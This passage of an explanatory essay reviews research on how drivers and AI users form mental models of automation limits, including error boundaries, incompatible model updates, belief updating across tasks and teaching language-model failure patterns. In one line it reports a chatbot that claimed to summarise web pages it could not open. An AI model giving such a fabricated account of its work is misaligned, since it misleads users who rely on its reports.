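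The Volvo drivers who expected the car to avoid the bag made an appraisal error, if their own accounts are right. A driver in the Virginia study who thought braking would be safer, but waited out of curiosity, made an intent error. A graduate student who doesn't trust a language model's references but submits them unchecked to meet a deadline makes the same kind of error. Better knowledge of the system's limits could correct the appraisal error. The Virginia driver and the student already have that knowledge, and would need a reason to act on it or an easier way to do so.

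An experimenter could tell the two kinds of error apart by asking people, just before a decision, whether they or the machine would do better, and then seeing which they choose. Asking after a failure is less reliable, because by then people know how it turned out. But asking beforehand may prompt them to think about the machine's limits, so the experimenter would also need a group that wasn't asked.

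### Teaching responsibility instead of limits

Calls for more driver training are common. Salehi (2025), for example, concludes that people need it to use systems such as Tesla's Autopilot safely. There is less agreement about what to teach. ACC alone has many limits, and drivers tend to forget those they never encounter. Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez have therefore studied training that focuses on the driver's responsibility to watch the road and be ready to act, instead of listing the system's limits.

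This approach spares the driver from having to recognise which limit applies. "You are driving, whatever the car is doing" covers motorcycles, garbage bags and faults that nobody has thought of. But a driver may sincerely accept responsibility and still not realise that a particular moment calls for action. The Volvo drivers heard about both their responsibility and the car's limits, and more than a quarter crashed, though the experiments can't show how well each message would have worked alone.

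In a recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a town both manually and with a system that steered and controlled the speed. They told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, so the drivers had to monitor the road constantly and take over to avoid a collision. This is close to the simplest limit an experiment could teach, because drivers did not have to remember a list or make difficult judgements about which hazards the system could handle.

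Even so, people reacted later with the automation on. When driving manually, most responded while a hazard was still developing, for example when a pedestrian was walking towards the road. With the automation on, they were more likely to wait until the pedestrian had become an actual danger. A mistaken belief about the system's abilities is unlikely to explain the delay, unless they didn't believe what they had been told.

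However, the instructions may have encouraged drivers to wait. Lee and colleagues also asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, and half of the hazards never developed, so a driver who took over for every approaching pedestrian would have disobeyed that request needlessly about half the time. Someone driving manually can ease off the accelerator with little downside, but a driver using automation has to decide whether to take over. This is also true on real roads, so some of the delay may come from how such systems work rather than from anything a course could correct.

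Having their hands off the wheel may also have slowed people's responses. Lee and colleagues cite another recent study in which drivers responded faster to failures that came without warning if the automation required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The Volvo experiments found no such benefit when there was an obstacle in the lane, so the effect of holding the wheel probably depends on the kind of failure.

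### Showing drivers how close the system is to its limits

Another approach is to put the information on the dashboard so drivers don't need to remember it. Russell and colleagues summarise a 2015 modelling study by Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee, which found that ACC failures in common driving situations could lead to crashes. Seppelt and Lee concluded that drivers need to step in before ACC fails, because they have so little time to respond afterwards. They recommended simple, continuous feedback that drivers can take in without looking at it directly, to help them accurately predict what ACC will do.

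Sharp bends are a good example of a limit that a car could display. Before their simulator study, Paula and colleagues' team drove a winding country road with Volkswagen and Tesla systems, and found that both could drift into the oncoming lane in tight curves. One reason is that such systems may apply a sideways acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared. The acceleration needed to stay in lane is

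v² / r

where v is the speed and r is the radius of the bend. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), a bend with a radius of 200 metres needs about 2.5, or 82% of what the system can provide. A bend with a radius of 150 metres needs about 3.3, which is 10% too much. A car with a good map could work this out before the bend and show the driver the margin shrinking.

On the road, the message telling the driver to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. In a simulator that reproduced this behaviour, none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. At 80 km/h, the car covers 26 to 39 metres in that time. Knowing that the system struggles in bends would help only if the driver could also tell that the bend ahead was too tight for it, and few people can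 estimate a bend's radius by eye.

A display of this kind works only for limits that the system can measure. ACC can compare the braking it needs behind a lorry with the braking it has available because it has detected the lorry. If it hasn't detected a stationary car, it has no distance to show, and the display looks the same as it does on an empty road. Drivers who have learned that the display warns them as a limit approaches might then take the lack of a warning as reassurance. For the queue round the bend, the display can show only that ACC isn't following anything, so the driver still has to look up and see the queue.

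## Experiments with AI advisers and language models

Someone reading an AI's answer often can't spot an error the way a driver can look up and see the queue, because a wrong answer can read just as well as a right one. The programmers who sent web links to a chatbot had this problem when it "summarised" pages it couldn't open.

AI tools are also harder for users to model because one system does so many things. A person might use the same assistant to correct an essay and to plan a holiday, and its success with the essay may predict little about how well it plans the holiday. Developers also keep replacing the underlying model while keeping the product's name, so what a user learned about its weaknesses may be wrong within months. Researchers have studied these difficulties mostly with simulated AI whose errors they control, which lets them work out what a well-informed user ought to expect.

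### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defined an AI's "error boundary" as a function that gives, for every input x and recommendation h(x), whether the recommendation is right:

f: (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

The user's mental model is a second function, which gives whether the user trusts the AI on that input:

m: x′ → {true, false}

The symbol x′ stands for the features of the case that the user can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their tablets, while the AI has only the electronic record. If the AI's errors depend on something the user can't see, some right and wrong recommendations will look identical to the user, who won't learn to tell them apart even with experience.

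Bansal's team built a game to study how people learn a boundary. Online workers labeled objects on a factory inspection line as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so workers could not learn to do the inspection themselves. They could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square.

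Workers did better when the boundary was simple (one such combination of features rather than two) and when Marvin was always wrong inside it and always right outside it. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

Marvin was wrong about all small circles. One worker's record shows that the worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost more money on small blue ones. The worker later slipped up on another small red circle, and only then seems to have worked out that colour was irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like the early one "over-fitted", because it covers only some of the cases in which the system fails. A driver who has noticed that ACC misses vans in the rain and lorries on bends, but not that all of them were stationary, also has an over-fitted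 model.

These results probably make learning look easier than it is. The researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but some of them may have tried and failed. Marvin's errors were also frequent, expensive and immediately obvious.

### When a more accurate AI makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same researchers, considers what happens to a user's mental model when the AI changes. It describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

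In an invented example, a doctor sees 1,000 patients and checks the AI's advice for all but the 200 who are elderly. The old AI made 50 errors, all among the patients she checked, and she caught them. The new AI makes only 20 errors, but all of them are among the elderly patients, so the number she misses rises from none to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with Marvin over 150 objects. After the 75th, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a "compatible" update, which introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. Other workers got an incompatible update, which made Marvin wrong about objects it had got right before. Compatible updates improved the team's results, but workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

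The payoffs explain why. The table gives expected earnings per object, assuming that all the errors after the incompatible update fall outside the old boundary:

| What the worker does | No update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 cents | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps to the old boundary | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Knows the new boundary | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A worker who sticks to an outdated mental model after the incompatible update earns less than one who has no mental model and accepts every recommendation. With the outdated model, the worker presses the compute button when Marvin is right and still accepts its recommendations when they are wrong.

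However, these payoffs made it very hard for an incompatible update to help. Knowing the new boundary perfectly is worth only 0.2 cents more per object than knowing the old one, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. A single mistaken acceptance costs 16 cents, so one such mistake after the update would leave an otherwise perfect worker worse off. The experiment shows that an update can hurt a team, but the arithmetic suggests that an update could help if errors cost less, accuracy improved more or workers used the AI for longer.

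To see whether ordinary machine learning produces such updates, the researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old classifier got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both get right) / (cases the old one gets right)

For one method of predicting deaths in hospital, the second classifier was better overall but had a compatibility of only 40%. Other combinations of method and task scored between 53% and 76%. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a large change, so routine updates may be less disruptive.

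A high score isn't necessarily reassuring either. The doctor's new AI is still right about 930 of the 950 patients the old one got right, so its compatibility score is 98%. The score measures the number of new errors, but she also needs to know whether they fall among the patients she has stopped checking.

Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full version of the paper, reports that this can improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which further improvement reduces accuracy more. It is less clear which of the old version's correct answers developers should protect in a chatbot with millions of users who trust it with different things.

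### One opinion of the AI for many tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults an AI that did three jobs, whereas Marvin did only one. The AI judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

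Each person did ten trials of each task, in one of six orders, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial they chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do any of that task. A simpler analysis gives 4 points, but some of that probably comes from people who rate everything highly, which the main analysis allows for. By the lower estimate, someone who rated the AI at 85% after the picture questions would expect it to be 12 points better at grammar than someone who rated it at 45%.

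Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and they had no way of knowing that its accuracy on one task didn't predict its accuracy on the next. If you find that a new colleague writes badly, it isn't irrational to wonder about their arithmetic. The carry-over was a mistake in this experiment because of how the researchers had set the accuracy levels. With a real assistant, whether it is a mistake depends on how closely the assistant's abilities are correlated.

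In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people expected an AI to do better than other people and to vary less from topic to topic. They had 203 online workers answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimate how well either another person or an AI had done on the same questions. Workers who never learned the actual scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on each set of 12 questions, and other people 0.8 points above. Someone who expects an AI to be about equally good at everything will naturally apply what they learn about it on one task to the next.

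General attitudes also affected what people expected. In the three-task experiment, people's starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy also started out slightly more optimistic, so people who feel they understand AI are not necessarily more wary of it.

### Why opinions of the AI seemed to change slowly

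Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (a slope of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). This seems to conflict with the ship-classification experiments, in which students' estimates swung with the latest outcome, as the two-speed delta rule describes.

Much of the conflict may come from what the researchers compared people with. Biswas and colleagues worked out a separate Bayesian standard for each participant from that person's own answers to two hypothetical questions. Before each task, participants said what they would think of the AI if its next answer turned out to be right, and what they would think if it was wrong. Suppose someone rated the AI at 70%, and said they would go up to 73% after a right answer and down to 63% after a wrong one. Those answers imply that their starting belief is as firm as if it came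 from nine earlier observations. The Bayesian change on trial t is then

(outcome − current Bayesian estimate) / (9 + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A slope of about half therefore means that people changed their minds about half as much as their own hypothetical answers implied. One explanation is that they were too slow to learn. Another is that they overestimated how much one answer would sway them, perhaps because a question about what you would think after an error invites you to name a noticeably lower number. The experiment can't separate these.

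The length of the task also matters, because a Bayesian user gives each new outcome less weight than the last and a simple delta-rule user doesn't. Take a delta-rule user who always moves 10% of the way, and a Bayesian whose starting belief is worth only two observations:

| Trial | Bayesian moves | Delta-rule user moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% of the gap | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
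| 100 | 1% | 10% |

Over ten trials, the delta-rule user moves on average about 60% as far as the Bayesian and seems to react too little. Over 160 trials, the length of the longest ship experiment, the same user moves nearly four times as far as the Bayesian and seems to overreact. The two sets of results could therefore come from people who learn in much the same way. If so, the slope in the three-task experiment should rise between the first trial and the tenth, which the researchers could check with their existing data.

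The average change can also be modest even when hardly anyone makes a modest change. This happens if people usually keep their original estimate, as they did in *The Belief Update Gate*, but sometimes change it a lot.

In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, participants' estimates of the other player's performance shifted quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and slowly after that. Each set had 12 questions, so the quick shift took 48 to 72 answers, several times as many as anyone saw in one of the ten-trial tasks. Even after all 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate humans.

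### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

Biswas and colleagues contradict themselves on whether people's confidence in their own ability affects how much they rely on the AI. They write in the abstract that confidence reduces reliance when beliefs about the AI stay constant, but in the introduction that it has no effect once they control for those beliefs. Their results support the abstract. In the analysis that includes both factors, belief in the AI made people more likely to hand over the question, and self-confidence made them less likely to (p < 0.001 for both).

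If someone is equally likely to answer a question themselves or hand it to the AI, the fitted model implies that rating the AI 10 points higher would raise their chance of handing it over from 50% to about 55%. Being 10 points more confident in their own answer would lower that chance from 50% to about 46%.

A user therefore needs an accurate picture of their own ability as well as the AI's. Suppose the AI is right about travel plans 60% of the time and the user knows this, so their mental model of the AI is accurate. If the user is right 50% of the time but thinks they are right 80% of the time, they will reject the AI's plans and do worse. If they are right 80% of the time but think they are right only 50% of the time, they will over-rely on the AI.

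Participants had to choose before they saw the AI's answer. Most people who use a chatbot read the answer first and can reject it if it looks wrong. Seeing the answer first should help when errors are visible, but it may do harm when a wrong answer is persuasive.

### Errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones

People might expect an AI that can do a hard task to manage easier ones, as they would with a person. Someone who can do long division can presumably add. AI systems don't always follow this pattern. They have failed to count the letters in common words, even though they could summarise huge amounts of text. Researchers call this uneven profile of abilities the "jagged frontier".

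In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rely on an AI tool less when it fails on easy tasks than when it fails on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because they are surprising and make the tool seem unpredictable.

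Bids fell as the number of errors rose, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. There was no clear difference between bids after errors on easy diagrams and bids after errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25, p = 0.16). Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more, and in a follow-up analysis these errors put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. People who follow AI news may have already learned that it sometimes fails at simple things.

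The bids fell less than the tool's record would justify. If participants expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, each attempt would be worth 45 cents at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at a 50% rate. The difference is 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. This gap is an imprecise measure of under-reaction, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions, and writing them took effort.

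The main tests don't show whether people notice which tasks an AI fails at, because they compared average bids over all the new diagrams, which were a mixture of easy, middling and hard ones. A participant who had learned exactly which diagrams the tool could do would bid high on those and low on the others. Their average might be the same as that of someone who had learned only the overall success rate and bid the same amount every time. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have to compare each person's bids on easy diagrams with their bids on hard ones.

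Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan addressed that question more directly in 2024 by studying what they call the "human generalization function", which is how people use an AI's answer to one question to predict its performance on others. Anthis and colleagues cite them for the finding that people who see an example of an AI's performance often can't use it effectively to predict how the AI will do on a different task. A user who sees a correct answer to a hard chemistry question might reasonably expect a correct answer to an easy one, but the jagged frontier makes that inference unreliable.

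Anthis and colleagues suggest that the frontier may not need to resemble a human's as long as users can tell where it lies. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people aren't surprised that it can multiply and can't write a letter. Anthis and colleagues propose comparing errors that follow an obvious pattern with errors that follow a hidden one. Evidence on this is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

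### Writers who learned how the assistant works

If users struggle to learn an AI's boundary from examples, teaching them how it works might help. Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model produces suggestions, how the system filters them, and how the text already on the page affects them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter.

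Whenever a writer asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. They expected writers with the fuller explanation to accept fewer of the faulty suggestions and produce letters with fewer mistakes.

The longer video taught people how the system works, judging by their answers to three questions about its mechanism. But their letters contained more errors for their length, as measured by the grammar checker Grammarly, a moderate and statistically significant difference (about two-thirds of a standard deviation). They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word of text. The groups hardly differed in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, and independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone were about the same.

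Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. If so, a better mental model can cause over-reliance, but the evidence is thin. In their eight-person pilot, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by writers who had learned only how to use the assistant, and 11% of those accepted by writers who had also learned how it works. The pilot was too small to establish much, but the main study's difference on this measure also fell short of significance (p = 0.08).

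The groups also differed in language background. Sixteen of the 24 writers who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who watched the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this explained the difference in accepting faulty suggestions, though 48 people are too few to rule it out. The imbalance is a bigger concern for the errors in the finished letters, which include mistakes people typed themselves. Second-language writers may make more of those with or without an assistant. The longer video may also have tired people. The group that watched it did worse on the most basic quiz question, whether the assistant uses AI at all.

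Even if the effect is real, the experiment provides little evidence on whether knowing a system's limits helps, because the longer video didn't teach any limits that mattered here. The researchers created the mistakes by having the language model rewrite two randomly chosen suggestions, so the mistakes didn't come from the mechanism the video described. Knowing about the camera can help a driver foresee where lane keeping will fail, but knowing that the assistant predicts likely continuations could not help writers work out which suggestions had been altered. Learning that the system filters its suggestions might even have led people to assume that it had removed the bad ones.

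The instruction that produced the mistakes specified an error within the first eight words. Writers told that two in five suggestions contained a mistake, usually near the beginning, would have known where to look without understanding language models. An experiment could test which kind of knowledge prevents errors by giving one group this information and another group the explanation of the mechanism.

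All the writers noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so a lack of knowledge may not have been the main problem. They tended to choose suggestions for how well they fitted the letter, and some reported fixing the mistakes afterwards. The mistakes they missed seem to have come more from lapses in checking than from not expecting any.

The writers in Rismani's study were at least told accurately how their assistant normally worked. Some AI systems also explain their own answers, but Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer, and so give users unjustified confidence.

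### Teaching people where a language model fails

A more direct approach is to tell users which kinds of question an AI gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed giving users "behavior descriptions", which describe how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In the same year, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues built a system that finds an AI's failure patterns, describes them in words and teaches them to users. This teaching helped people classify images more accurately with an AI, but did not make them more accurate at answering multiple-choice exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

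Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why it had failed with the language model. They first asked whether there was anything to teach, using two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = (AI's errors in the group) / (all the AI's errors)

error ratio = (wrong answers in the group) / (right answers in the group)

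A pattern is worth teaching if its coverage and error ratio are both high enough. High coverage means the pattern accounts for many of the errors, and a high error ratio means it doesn't also include many questions the AI gets right. In the invented ACC figures from earlier, the system handled all 995 moving vehicles and one of the five stationary ones. "Stationary vehicles" has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 4, so it is well worth teaching. "Vehicles" also has a coverage of 100%, but its error ratio is only 0.004.

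Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. On 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill they required, GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded the threshold on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, exceeded it on one, which accounted for 11.2%. The researchers excluded another skill, on which accuracy was zero, because it would have distorted the comparison, although a kind of problem that a model always gets wrong would seem the most useful to teach users about.

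The patterns existed, but finding them automatically was harder. The researchers had another language model score how well automatically written descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar's method averaged no more than 3.25 for any combination of model and question set. A simpler method, showing GPT-4o a list of wrong answers and asking what they had in common, often scored nearer 4. Mozannar's participants may therefore have studied vague or misleading descriptions.

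Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, using Mozannar's questions and descriptions. They asked people whether they would use the AI for each question and compared these choices with whether the AI got it right, rather than measuring how many questions people got right with the AI's help. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 chose better when to use the AI, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

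The improvement was uneven. Accuracy at anticipating the AI's failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The descriptions named nearly all the subjects on which accuracy improved. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't really fit the questions. They knew the pattern but misjudged which cases fell under it. Recognising those cases is the second of the five conditions for an accurate model to prevent over-reliance.

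The study had no comparison group, and people saw the same 20 questions before and after, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about them twice. Seeing the questions twice wouldn't easily explain why the gains were concentrated in the subjects the descriptions named.

### Why better predictions didn't produce better answers

People can correctly predict that an AI will get a question wrong and still not know the right answer. As Stringham and colleagues argue, this is a good reason not to judge the teaching by joint accuracy, but it also limits how much the teaching can help someone who needs the answer.

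It could easily backfire at their own threshold. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI still answers two questions in three correctly. On 30 such questions, someone who follows the AI gets 20 right, while someone who has learned not to use it, and can answer only half of them alone, gets 15. Not using the AI for these questions improves joint accuracy only if the user would be right more than two-thirds of the time without it. Most people wouldn't be right that often on questions from a professional exam.

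Marvin's players could always get the right label by pressing the compute button. Drivers can similarly fall back on the brake, and people using a language model can sometimes run the program, look up the reference or ask a colleague. In those cases, knowing when to distrust the AI should improve the result if the check is worth the time. Where no better source is available, users can only treat the answer as uncertain. That is still valuable if they would otherwise have acted on it with confidence, but a score for right and wrong answers doesn't measure that benefit.

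The two results came from different people as well as different measures. Stringham's team first tried recruiting online workers, but in a pilot with six of them, many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Measuring both predictions and joint accuracy in the same people would show whether the change of measure explains the difference in results.

### How newer models change the lesson

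Both teaching studies used GPT-3.5-turbo, which dates from 2023, as does the closely related model in Rismani's writing assistant. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Models available at the end of 2026 are much better at school maths than any of these, so the particular patterns found in these studies are not a reliable guide to a current assistant.

Better models leave fewer errors to warn people about, but those that remain may be harder to describe. Stringham and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's users would need to learn only one pattern instead of five. But a user who learned it perfectly would still be unprepared for almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors on those problems. The pattern also wasn't easy to find automatically, since the simple prompting method that did well elsewhere scored only 3 on it, a "moderate match".

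Old warnings can also cause under-use. Suppose a model gets 40% of fraction problems wrong and its successor gets 4% wrong. The warning "don't use it for fractions" was sensible for the old model, but users who still follow it get no benefit from the improvement. This can happen even if the update is compatible in Bansal's sense, meaning that it introduces no new errors. Anyone who teaches failure patterns would have to test each new version and withdraw outdated warnings as well as issue new ones.

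The experiments with scripted errors should date more slowly, because they are about how people learn and don't depend on a particular model's abilities. But their participants saw the AI fail 10% to 70% of the time, and then immediately saw the correct answer or a visible result. People who use a current model for routine work will see far fewer failures, and will often have to discover for themselves that an answer was wrong.
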